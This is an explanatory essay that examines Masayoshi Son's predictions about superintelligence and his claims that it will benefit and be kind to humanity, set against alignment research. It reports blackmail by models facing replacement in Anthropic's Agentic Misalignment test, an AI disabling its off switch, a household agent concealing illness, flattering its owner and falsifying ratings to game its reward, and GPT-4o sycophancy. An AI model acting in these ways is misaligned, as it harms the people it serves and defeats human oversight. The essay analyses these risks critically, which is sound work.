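# Masayoshi Son on the benefits and dangers of superintelligence

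## Who Masayoshi Son is and what he means by superintelligence

Masayoshi Son (born 1957) is a Japanese entrepreneur and investor. He founded SoftBank in 1981 as a software distributor, expanded it into internet portals, broadband and mobile phones, and now runs it as SoftBank Group, a holding company with very large investments in artificial intelligence. In 2016 SoftBank bought Arm, the British company whose chip designs are used in almost every smartphone, and it still owns about 90% of Arm, according to Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*. Son also chairs Stargate, a joint venture with ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX to build AI data centres in the United States. SoftBank is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, according to SoftBank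 Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It had finished paying by early October, which brought its total investment to $64.6 billion for roughly 13% of the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*.

Son says publicly that AI far beyond human intelligence will arrive very soon and will be good for people. He wrote in *CEO Message* (2026), his yearly letter to investors, that if people use it the right way, humanity "will become richer, freer, and happier."

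He also profits if AI grows fast. In the same letter he set a target of raising the value of SoftBank's holdings, net of debt, from ¥74 trillion in June 2026 to ¥1 quadrillion in 2042, more than thirteen times as much. A year earlier, in his letter for SoftBank Group's 2025 report, he predicted that within ten years a handful of companies leading in superintelligence would generate value equal to at least 5% of the world's GDP, perhaps at profit margins near 50%. He wanted SoftBank to be one of them. "I am going all in," he wrote. He is exposed to losses too. SoftBank lost $7 billion in the three months to September 2026, and *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) attributed the loss to worries about AI investments.

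So Son has a motive to believe, and to tell others, that the technology is near, will repay the money and does not need to be slowed down. That is a good reason to check each of his claims against people who do not share his position, though it does not refute any of them. Son also held some of this belief before he committed the money. In 2010, five years before OpenAI existed, SoftBank's 30-year plan described computers that would learn and think on their own. In 2017 Son told an audience in Barcelona that he had bought Arm because of the growth of computing ability, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. His record as a forecaster is mixed. Reuters (2023) judged that events had largely confirmed his predictions about the mobile internet but not those about the "internet of things", the network of connected household and industrial devices.

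### AGI, ASI and the moving dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about the level of a capable human across most tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far surpasses human intelligence. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2024, Son put AGI at one to ten times smarter than humans and ASI at 10,000 times. He thought ASI would require people to change how they live. If AI ended up only modestly smarter than people, he said, "then we don't need to change the way of living" (Robson, 2024, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*). According to Quartz, he pictured ASI as many models working together like the neurons of a brain.

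Son has changed these definitions over time. In October 2023, at SoftBank's annual conference in Tokyo, he said that AGI would be ten times more intelligent than *the sum total* of all human intelligence. Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）*, a Japanese school handout that quotes the lecture at length, reports that he measured ASI in the same way, at 10,000 times the human total. Eight months later he was using a single human being as the measure. *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) specifies the most intelligent person on the planet. If intelligence added up like weight, then with a world population of about eight billion, the AGI of 2023 would equal 80 billion people and the ASI of 2024 only 10,000. Son probably never meant anyone to do this calculation. But as he has moved his predicted dates for ASI closer, he has also lowered the level of intelligence it requires,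 at least on paper.

Son changed his description of ASI again in the June 2026 letter, writing that it "cannot just be high intelligence" but must also support the evolution of humanity and operate "in harmony with human reason and morality". This is a reasonable aspiration, but using it as a definition would exclude an immensely capable AI that harmed people, and would make "ASI will be good for us" true by definition. Below, ASI refers only to capability, so how it would behave remains an open question.

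In Barcelona in February 2017, Son said that computers would exceed human intelligence within 30 years, or by 2047 (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). In October 2023 he predicted AGI in ten years and ASI in twenty, which means 2033 and 2043. He added that he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade. According to Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023), he expected AI ten times as intelligent as all humanity as early as 2030. In June 2024 he shortened his estimates to three to five years for AGI and ten for ASI, which put ASI in the mid-2030s. On 1 June 2026 he told CNBC that superintelligence was coming "in the next two years".

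Son based this on conversations with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's engineers. He said afterwards that "a model is designing" a future model, Quartz reported from the interview. Once a model can design its successor, he reasoned, human engineers will soon not be smart enough to do that job. Each new model will then design the next, until the result is "exponentially smarter than all of us". Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Son expected the same to happen with every other major model, according to Asianet Newsable.

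OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models, but it pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 model that it called "instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions to diagnose the model's own training runs, oversee its deployment and evaluate test results. This was real help with the engineering, but well short of designing a successor. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also said that no system could yet design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, though this might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Son's account fits the direction both companies describe, but it is second-hand and goes further than either would confirm at the time.

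Son's argument also depends on how far better designs can make up for scarce hardware, which he did not address. Training a model takes chips and electricity, even if another model designed it. He told his shareholders the same month that power and data centres could limit the evolution of AI, and he is spending heavily on both. If hardware limits the pace of progress, better designs will speed it up but may not produce the exponential climb he described.

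Son also said in the interview that his ten-year estimate of 2024 had been deliberately cautious. He had privately expected superintelligence in four years but held back because people would be shocked, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *“超级智能”两年内到来？* (2026). Four years from 2024 and two years from 2026 both give 2028, so by his own account his real forecast has not changed, and the news from OpenAI can only have made him surer of it. Nobody can check what he privately thought in 2024, but the admission shows that he chose at least one of his public dates for its effect on the audience, which is a reason for caution about the others.

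### What "10,000 times smarter" can mean

Son's figure of 10,000 began as an IQ score. His slides in 2015 compared an average human IQ of 100 with an AI IQ of 10,000. He used the same comparison in Barcelona two years later, calling the higher score "beyond average people's comprehension" (Total Telecom, 2017). On the most naive reading, those scores would make the AI 100 times as smart as a person, but Pressman's report of the Barcelona speech says 1,000 times. By 2023, Son was speaking of AI 10,000 times as smart as a person.

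Neither version survives a look at how IQ works. An IQ score is a ranking. Test makers give a set of problems to a large sample of people, set the average result at 100, and spread the rest along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Someone who scores 130 is two standard deviations above the mean and has done better than about 98% of people. That is all the number tells us. On the same curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would come out at around 195. For an IQ of 10,000 the calculation is

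(10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660

standard deviations above the mean. If the bell curve really continued that far, the share of people above the mark would be one in a number with more than 94,000 digits. There is no such person to rank against, and no test whose questions could tell an IQ of 10,000 from one of 5,000. The score measures nothing.

Multiplying IQs doesn't work because the scale has no true zero. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

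Son also derives the figure from brain cells. In the 2023 lecture he said that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human, so people would one day be to AI what goldfish are now to people. He repeated the ratio to the president of South Korea in December 2025, in remarks carried by SpaceDaily. In Barcelona Son put the human total at 30 billion neurons, which would give a goldfish three million; the usual estimate today is about 86 billion, which would give it nearly nine million. The exact count hardly matters, because the weak step is treating a ratio of neurons as a ratio of intelligence. Son himself said in the 2023 lecture that intelligence depends on learning as well as on the number of neurons. A newborn baby has roughly as many neurons as a physicist, so the number of neurons cannot explain the difference between them.

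The number would make more sense if it measured something that does have a zero, such as speed or the number of copies. An AI that thought like a competent person but 10,000 times faster would do a year of work in about 53 minutes. Alternatively, 10,000 such AIs could work side by side. Either would be tremendously useful, and people could still follow each AI's reasoning, given time. The goldfish image suggests a mind whose thoughts people could not follow at any speed. "10,000 times smarter" could mean any of these, and each carries different dangers.

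The figure still shows that Son expects a very large gap, much wider than the one between an average person and a genius. But no one can tell from it how large the gap would be, what the AI could do, or when it had arrived. In June 2028, therefore, no measurement could settle whether his two-year prediction came true. The looser use of AGI has the same problem. In Son's 2023 lecture, the term meant AI that overtakes people in nearly all subjects, but CEOInterviews' *Masayoshi Son on AI impact*, a second-hand profile, reports Son saying in 2026 that ChatGPT had already passed AGI "on many subjects".

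### Alignment, misuse and loss of control

When someone in Barcelona asked whether such machines could be dangerous, Son answered, "If we misuse it, it will be a risk." His answer assumes that people will be the ones using the AI. Much of the argument about superintelligence is about whether that will be true, and readers need three terms to follow it.

*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It is separate from making the system capable, since an AI can understand what people want and still act on another aim it picked up in training.

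*Misuse* is harm done by people who use a powerful AI for bad ends, such as a group that uses it to design a biological weapon. The AI may be doing exactly what its user intends. Son's warning in Kyoto in October 2026 about superintelligence "in the wrong hands" concerns misuse.

*Loss of control* is harm done by an AI that pursues aims of its own and that people can no longer correct or stop. It can happen even when the developers are careful and the users are decent. Keeping the AI away from criminals and hostile governments, the natural defence against misuse, does not prevent this harm, because the AI itself causes it.

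## The benefits he expects: cured diseases, longer lives and solved problems

At the White House launch of Stargate on 21 January 2025, Son promised that artificial superintelligence would solve "the issues that mankind would never, ever have thought that we could solve", according to the transcript of WBUR's *The most powerful tech mogul you’ve never heard of*. This promise is too broad to test, but Son has been much more specific on other occasions, especially about illness.

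### Curing cancer

In June 2024 Son told SoftBank's shareholders that AI thousands of times smarter than people might come up with cures for cancer. He expected such AI within ten years. Later that month, on 27 June, he announced SB Tempus, a joint venture with Tempus AI, a Chicago company that analyses patients' genes and medical records to suggest treatments. "We want to reduce the sorrow of death," he told a press conference in Tokyo. He said there that his father had died of cancer the year before, Nordot reported.

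Son was interested in the subject before his bereavement. In 2010 he asked people on Twitter what the saddest thing in life was. The most common answer, at 21%, was the death of someone close, according to SoftBank Group's *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision*. He returned to that question at the Tempus launch. The slides (SoftBank Group, 2024) start with the sadness of death, move on to cancer, which is still the leading cause of death in Japan, and end with what "human wisdom and ASI" would achieve together: "Driving Down Incurable Diseases" and "A Life Without Health Issues".

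The venture itself offered something much smaller, which was help in matching cancer patients to drugs and clinical trials. Two people with lung cancer can have tumours with different mutations, so a drug that works for one may do nothing for the other. Tempus sequences the tumour and combines the result with scans, tissue samples and medical history to suggest a suitable drug or trial. Son's slides showed that 96% of patients tested this way were offered a trial, against a US average of 27%. The 96% figure came from 500 Tempus patients in a 2019 study, and patients who are offered a trial may not join it or recover.

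Another comparison on the slides matters more for judging Son's promise. Tempus estimated that about 30% of cancer patients in the United States had genomic testing, but only 1% in Japan. One reason, according to the slides, was that Japanese patients could get the test only after they had exhausted the standard treatments. Somebody would have to change that rule and pay for the tests, even if AI became smarter.

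### From a candidate drug to a cure

Even if an ASI designed a molecule in one afternoon that could stop a common cancer, researchers would still have to find out whether it works. Researchers first test a new drug on cells and animals, mainly to see whether it is poisonous. In a phase 1 trial, doctors then give it to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether it shrinks tumours, usually in a hundred patients or so. In phase 3, doctors randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or the best existing treatment and wait to see which group lives longer. Designing the drug faster would not shorten this wait, because it takes five years to measure how many patients survive for five years.

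The American industry group BIO found that between 2011 and 2020, successful drugs across all diseases took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval. Only 5.3% of the cancer drugs that entered trials were approved. If discovery and laboratory work take another four years, the whole process lasts 14.5 years, and an AI that eliminated those four years would shorten it by 28%. Son's latest forecast implies that superintelligence will arrive in 2028. If trials and approval still took as long, a cure designed that year would reach patients around 2038.

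The drug rentosertib is a real example of this pattern. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and says that getting from one to the other took about 18 months. Xu and colleagues published the phase 2 results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The trial included 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is a good result for a small trial, but the project was about six years old when the results were published, and the large trials were still to come.

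Son's side can reasonably reply that AI may help more by producing better drugs than by speeding up the work. At a success rate of 5.3%, companies test about 19 cancer drugs in people for each one that reaches the market. If an AI understood the disease well enough to raise the rate to one in four, the same number of trials would yield nearly five times as many medicines. Better drugs are also quicker to test. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs roughly a quarter as many. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and he expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

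Part of the delay is also administrative. According to the Tempus slides, setting up a trial at a hospital and getting the first patient's consent typically took six to twelve months. Tempus said it took about two weeks to set up a trial and another three to ten days to get the first consent. Those figures come from a company selling the service, but the months spent on paperwork aren't biologically necessary.

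AI's ability to supply the ideas is much less doubtful than it was when Son spoke in 2024. His evidence then was GPT-4's score of 87% on a sample medical licensing exam, which tests what doctors already know. Since then AI has solved problems that nobody had been able to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that makes no random choices and finds the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's size. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. Results like these are the best evidence for Son's Stargate promise.

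Mathematics is also the field where an idea needs the least further work, because a proof is finished once it is correct, and a computer can often check it. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, and nobody was hurt. A similar mistake about a drug might show up only after several years and several hundred patients.

Automated laboratories could speed up all the drug research before phase 1 and might weed out bad drugs earlier, but trials in people would still be needed. In Kyoto in October 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described laboratories where robots would run hundreds of experiments in parallel and feed the results straight back to an AI. He also said that AI could already turn years of research into dozens of hours of work, according to 卜, in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*.

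Son may well be right that AI will find cures for some cancers by 2034. It is much less likely that many of those cures will be proven and in general use by then.

### Living to 200

Son made his boldest prediction about lifespan on 25 June 2010, when he presented SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision. He predicted that DNA therapy and artificial organs would raise average life expectancy to 200 years. This forecast was for around 2310, 300 years ahead. In Quartz's translation, he also imagined that chips would by then let people communicate as if by telepathy, perhaps even with dogs. His forecasts for 2040 were more modest, such as a phone that could store 500 billion songs.

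To make a 200-year life believable, Son pointed out that average life expectancy three centuries earlier had been only 33. But that average was low mainly because so many children died, and people who survived childhood often reached their fifties or sixties. Most of the gain since then came from more people reaching old age, whereas living to 200 would require extending the maximum human lifespan.

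A rough calculation shows how different. In adults, the risk of dying in a given year doubles with about every eight years of age. Cancer causes around a quarter of deaths in Japan. If a cure removed a quarter of the risk at every age, each person would have the risk of someone younger by

8 × log₂(1 / 0.75) ≈ 3.3 years

and would live about that much longer. Going from Japan's present life expectancy of about 84 to 200 means gaining 116 years. On the same curve, the risk at every age would have to fall by a factor of

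2^(116 / 8) ≈ 23,000.

For people to live to 200, medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing itself, because curing diseases one at a time will not be enough. This may be possible, since bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and a superintelligence might find out how. Confirming that a treatment given at 50 keeps people alive to 200 would take 150 years, although signs of slower ageing should appear much sooner.

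A more recent promise of longer lives has been wrongly attributed to Son. nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), a summary of a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone, credits him with predicting that AI will extend human lifespans and bring individual education to anyone with a smartphone. Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a fuller account of the same podcast, attributes both remarks to Blackstone's chairman, Stephen Schwarzman, who spoke after the interview. Son did talk about curing cancer in the interview.

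### Accidents, earthquakes, wars and a meteor

At the shareholder meeting of 21 June 2024, Son said that ASI would be able to help with disease, wars and even a meteor crashing into the Earth, Quartz reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In the Blackstone podcast of October 2026, he added that AI would end street accidents, predict natural disasters and offer solutions to them. The 2010 vision had already mentioned major earthquakes and unknown viruses.

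Lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle in most of these cases. People already know how to deflect an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. To protect the Earth from a larger one, governments need to pay for telescopes that can spot it years ahead and a rocket that is ready to launch.

Earthquakes are a harder problem because the information needed to predict them may not exist. No one has ever reliably predicted the time and place of a major earthquake. An ASI might find a warning that people have missed, but if faults give no warning, even an AI 10,000 times smarter than a person could not predict an earthquake. A perfect forecast would only help people get out of buildings in time, and someone would still have to strengthen or rebuild the buildings.

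Son's optimism looks most reasonable when applied to traffic. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, many because a driver was drunk, tired or distracted. Driverless cars already carry passengers in several cities, so the remaining work is to make them better and cheaper, and to replace more than a billion vehicles.

Son's argument looks weakest on war. Governments at war usually have peace plans, but they want the same land or don't believe that the other side will keep its word. An AI could draft a better treaty and help to monitor it, but both sides would still have to accept it, and a government with a much stronger AI than its enemy might prefer to fight. Son seemed to recognise part of this in Kyoto in October 2026. "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," he said, as Constantin reported, and he asked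 countries to build trust so that they could control superintelligence. He now wanted peace so that people could cope with ASI, which he had offered in 2024 as a help against war.

### Robots, tutors and free time

Son's promises about daily life are his most modest, and closer to what already exists. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, his June letter to investors, Son (2026) described ASI as a tutor for each student, a diligent assistant for researchers and a guide for patients during treatment. He also described robots taking over work in space, in deep water and at disaster sites, and heavy labour in factories, on building sites and on farms. In 2010 he had already hoped that robots at disaster sites would spare firefighters from risking their lives. At the 2024 shareholder meeting he imagined robots that clean the house and play with children, according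 to Digi.no's *Softbank-sjefen vil skape kunstig super-intelligens* (2024).

The letter says that people will be "freed from dangerous jobs and grueling work". Son went further in the Blackstone podcast, saying that people would no longer have to do what they didn't want to do and would have more time for sport, family and friends. He gave washing the dishes, which he does himself, as an example of a job for robots.

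In his letter, Son promises that people will be richer as well as freer, but he doesn't propose a way to share the income from the robots. A robot that washes dishes gives its owner more free time, but a farm worker replaced by a robot also loses his wage. Whether he is better off depends on who owns the robot and how the income from it is shared, through taxes, public services or shares in the companies. Machines could produce enough for everyone while many people became poorer, and better machines wouldn't solve that problem.

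### A fifth of the world economy

Son has also estimated how much of the world economy AI will replace. In early 2025 he told an investment conference in Miami that it would replace at least 5% of world GDP within ten years, or $9 trillion a year, so nobody should be scared of spending a few trillion dollars on it. His June 2025 letter, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, repeated the 5% figure. By 14 July 2026 he was saying that AI-related industries would "replace" about 20% in 2040, Ono (2026) reported in *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*. In Kyoto that October he put the share at at least 20%, or $46 trillion, and called this only the beginning, according to 卜.

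If $46 trillion is 20% of the world economy, the whole economy would be $230 trillion. World GDP in 2026 is roughly $120 trillion, so Son's figures imply growth of about 4.7% a year until 2040, before adjusting for inflation. That is close to the average since 2000. He forecasts that AI companies will take a very large share of an economy growing at about its usual pace, which is strange if machines thousands of times smarter than people have been at work for a decade. Either he expects much less from superintelligence than his speeches suggest, or he calculated the share without considering how ASI would affect the total.

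The forecast is more useful to SoftBank's investors than to anyone who wants to know whether life will improve, because GDP measures what people spend. An expensive drug that barely worked could add billions of dollars to GDP, far more than a cancer cure that cost a few dollars.

Many of the researchers who worry most about superintelligence would accept much of what Son hopes for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn that it could kill everyone, argued in his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that a well-designed AI could help humanity survive its other dangers. But these researchers doubt that people will live, or stay in control, long enough to enjoy the benefits. The slow pace of clinical trials makes that doubt more serious. If a superintelligence arrives in 2028 and its cancer drugs in 2038, people have to get through the ten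 years in between, when an AI that escaped their control could already do harm.

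## Why he expects superintelligence to treat humans well

Son has usually played this danger down because he thinks a superintelligence would have no reason to harm people. When he met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, in Seoul on 5 December 2025, he told him that "we will become fish" and AI would become like humans. But he said that people try to make their pets happy and live in peace with them, and that a superintelligence would not need to eat anyone because "ASI does not eat protein". Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now", according to *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans win Nobel Prize* (Lee and Hotham, AFP, 2025).

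### An AI that doesn't eat

Son had made the remark about protein before, in a conversation with Sam Altman. He assumes that creatures attack each other to get something from the other's body, usually food. An AI runs on electricity, so it has no such motive.

This is true of lions and zebras, but people have wiped out many species they never wanted to eat. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent that lived on a single Australian island, died out after rising seas repeatedly flooded the island. People had warmed the climate for reasons unrelated to the animal. Yudkowsky made the same point about AI in a 2008 essay, writing that it might neither hate you nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

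The general form of this objection is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, an AI whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can both use more chips and electricity, and both will fail if somebody switches them off too early.

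Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and it estimates a 10% chance that people will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if it leaves the switch alone, and 90% if it disables the switch. An AI that cares only about the task will disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. To prevent this, its makers have to give it another goal that outweighs the nine-percentage-point gain, such as respecting a decision to stop it.

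In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested how AI models would behave in this position. They gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so the percentage is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the test does show that an AI can threaten a person even though it has no need for food.

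Son's own plans also show how much an AI can need. In his June 2026 letter, he described a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, with 10 gigawatts of power generation to run it. At full power the data centre would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, as much as eight million American homes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a superintelligence that keeps building power plants and computers until their waste heat makes the Earth unliveable.

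An AI today needs people to run the power stations and repair the machines, so it would be foolish to attack them. One could defend Son's view on these grounds, but he is working to end that dependence. According to Wallstreetcn, he said in the Blackstone podcast that SoftBank had begun mass-producing robots in a factory where robots build robots.

A more lasting reply is that there is plenty of energy elsewhere. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could build in space could leave people the whole planet and give up very little energy. It would only have to care about people a tiny bit, but their safety would then depend on its caring, and the protein argument was supposed to work even if it didn't care.

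### Goldfish and their owners

According to the pet argument, a superintelligence might care about people because it is fond of them, the way people are fond of their goldfish.

But people are much less kind to other fish. Mood and Brooke (2024) estimated that people catch between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. Son can answer that an AI doesn't eat, but the example still shows that being much cleverer than an animal does not make people kind to it. How people treat fish depends on what they want from them.

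Son once compared people to less lovable animals. In his 2010 speech, Quartz reported, he said that "we look down on amebas and insects" and that within a century people would be less than amoebas compared with a single chip. He put the gap between humans and insects at about 30,000 times and called it tiny. By that measure, an AI with 10,000 times human intelligence would need to become only three times smarter for people to be like insects to it. Son expects each model to design a better one, so the gap between AI and people might not stay like the one between people and goldfish for long.

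The owner of even a well-kept pet decides what it eats, whether it breeds and often when it dies. Over centuries, breeders turned a dull-coloured carp into the goldfish, including varieties whose eyes bulge so much that they see badly, because people liked the look. A superintelligence could be just as fond of people and still alter them to suit its taste, even in ways that harm them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this loss of control over one's own future the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans share a common ancestor, but humans became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Most people like gorillas, yet both gorilla species are critically endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests.

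Gorillas also provide the best argument for Son's view. The number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 today because governments and charities guarded their forests and vets treated sick animals. People did this as they became richer and learned more about gorillas. A superintelligence with far more wealth and knowledge might be kinder still. But people also used their wealth to build factory farms, so becoming richer does not guarantee kindness.

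Fortune reported that in October 2023 Son called people who resisted AI goldfish. Anyone could avoid that label by adopting AI, but in Seoul he applied it to everyone. He said the gap between humans and superintelligence would come from hardware, not from training or experience, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News (2025). If so, people could not close it by studying harder.

Lee seemed worried about more than survival. He asked whether an ASI could win the Nobel Prize in Literature, which the South Korean novelist Han Kang had won in 2024. "I do not believe this is a desirable situation," he said. "I think it will," Son replied, without addressing Lee's objection.

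### Happier when people are happier

In the October 2026 Blackstone podcast, Son suggested that AI and people would want the same thing. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese account, he said AIs would be happier if people were happier, for instance because people no longer died of cancer. If he is right, an AI has a selfish reason to look after people.

He had made a more technical version of this claim on 3 October 2024 at SoftBank World, the group's annual conference for business customers. He described household agents that would watch over the family's health, call the doctor, buy the groceries, pick investments and teach the children. He said people could design agents "whose greatest reward is your happiness", according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank's Son Sees AI Running Households in a Few Years* (2024). In machine learning, a *reward* is a number that scores what a system does, and training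 changes the system to earn higher scores.

It is often unclear whether Son is predicting that AI will be kind or demanding it. At SoftBank World he said that people "can design" such agents, which makes kindness a choice for engineers. But he also said that the technology "will evolve to a point" where happiness is its greatest reward, as though this would happen whatever engineers chose. In the June 2026 letter he was mostly making demands. He made morality part of the definition of ASI and said that ASI should be "guided by wisdom". These are good goals for engineers, but they are not evidence that engineers will achieve them.

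In his June 2025 letter in SoftBank Group's annual report, Son wrote that an AI that surpassed humans without having empathy or care "could pose significant risks". But he did not believe that AI was "that foolish", since humanity had created and nurtured it. He seems to think that cruelty is foolish, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore avoid it.

Bostrom argued against this in a 2012 paper. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. If someone reversed a strong chess program's scoring so that a loss counted as a win, the program would search just as deeply as before and become very good at losing, because nothing in the search itself would lead it to aim for a win instead.

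Son came close to this view himself in 2010. In the vision that SoftBank Group still publishes, he divided the brain's work into emotion, which sets goals, and knowledge and wisdom, which are the tools for reaching them. He did not assume that greater knowledge and wisdom would bring kind goals. He thought that whether to give computers emotions would become the biggest debate in human history, and he wanted people to give them "kindness" and "love". By 2025 he expected much of that kindness to come from intelligence itself.

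Some philosophers would agree with Son. If there are moral truths, and if anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, then a superintelligence might discover that it should be good. Bostrom replied that an agent could be extremely good at prediction and planning without being moved by moral truths. The question is unsettled, so it would be unwise to rely on a particular answer.

Son's remark about nurture gives him a better argument. The orthogonality thesis is only that a brilliant and indifferent AI is possible, and engineers do not pick goals at random. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it by people explaining how to behave, and developers then train them to be helpful and honest. This makes a kind AI far more likely than you would expect from the thesis alone. But an AI could understand kindness without being kind, just as a con man can know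 exactly what a caring friend would say and use it to take someone's money.

### Rewarding an AI for happiness

Suppose engineers accept Son's proposal and build a household agent whose reward is its owner's happiness. They can't measure happiness directly, so they have to use a stand-in. For example, the agent might ask its owner every evening to rate the day from 0 to 10, and its reward would be the total of those ratings.

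The owner usually answers 7. One day the agent notices early signs of diabetes. If it tells him, he will be frightened and answer 4 for a month. Then he will have to give up many of his favourite foods and will answer 6 for the rest of the year. The agent would lose

30 × 3 + 335 × 1 = 425 points

in the first year, while the damage from untreated diabetes might take ten years to appear. If the engineers count only one year's ratings, the agent does best by saying nothing.

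They could instead count the ratings over the owner's whole life. The agent would then have a good reason to mention the diabetes, because a sick man gives low ratings for a long time. But it would also have better ways to earn points. It could ask its question straight after dinner, when he is in a good mood, or flatter him, or hint that low ratings make it sad. A more capable agent could get into the database and record a 10 every evening, regardless of how he felt, which would add 3 × 365 = 1,095 points a year.

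A weak agent can't do much to influence the ratings directly, so the easiest way for it to raise them is to make its owner happier, and it will pass its tests. Problems start once the agent can influence the rating more easily than it can improve its owner's life. A reward that works well for a household assistant in 2026 could therefore fail with an ASI.

OpenAI ran into a mild form of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. OpenAI spotted the mistake because users noticed the flattery and complained, but they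 might not notice it from a superintelligence, which would presumably be better at flattery.

Russell and his colleagues have proposed a more careful way of building an AI that wants what people want. The AI should be unsure what that is and treat people's decisions as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out the consequences in *The Off-Switch Game*. Imagine that an agent is considering a surprise for its owner, such as selling his house. It thinks there is an 80% chance that he would gain 10 points and a 20% chance that he would lose 20. If it goes ahead at once, the expected result is

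0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the agent asks first and its owner always judges correctly, he will allow the sale when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected result is 0.8 × 10 = 8. An agent that wants the best for its owner will ask first and let him keep his off switch.

This arrangement works less well in Son's picture than in most others, because his ASI is so much cleverer than its owner. If the owner judges wrongly with probability *e*, asking him is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting alone only if he is wrong less than a third of the time. If the agent is 99% sure that the sale is good, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will ask only if its owner is wrong less than about 2% of the time, and few people judge house sales that reliably. The agent may be just as confident if training has given it a slightly wrong idea of what its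 owner values.

### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the expert whose view is closest to Son's. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that people would not be able to keep superintelligent AI submissive, because it would find ways around their controls. He proposed building AI with something like maternal instincts. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

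Son had wanted something similar in 2010, when he wrote that giving a computer higher emotions "will actually lead to control". He deserves some credit for telling shareholders this when few company founders did. But he called superintelligence with kindness and love "the right evolutionary path", and by 2025 he was telling investors that AI wouldn't be foolish enough to lack empathy. Hinton said in Las Vegas that he doesn't know how to build the instinct. He wants researchers to work on it urgently because he thinks AI may otherwise replace us, and he has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%.

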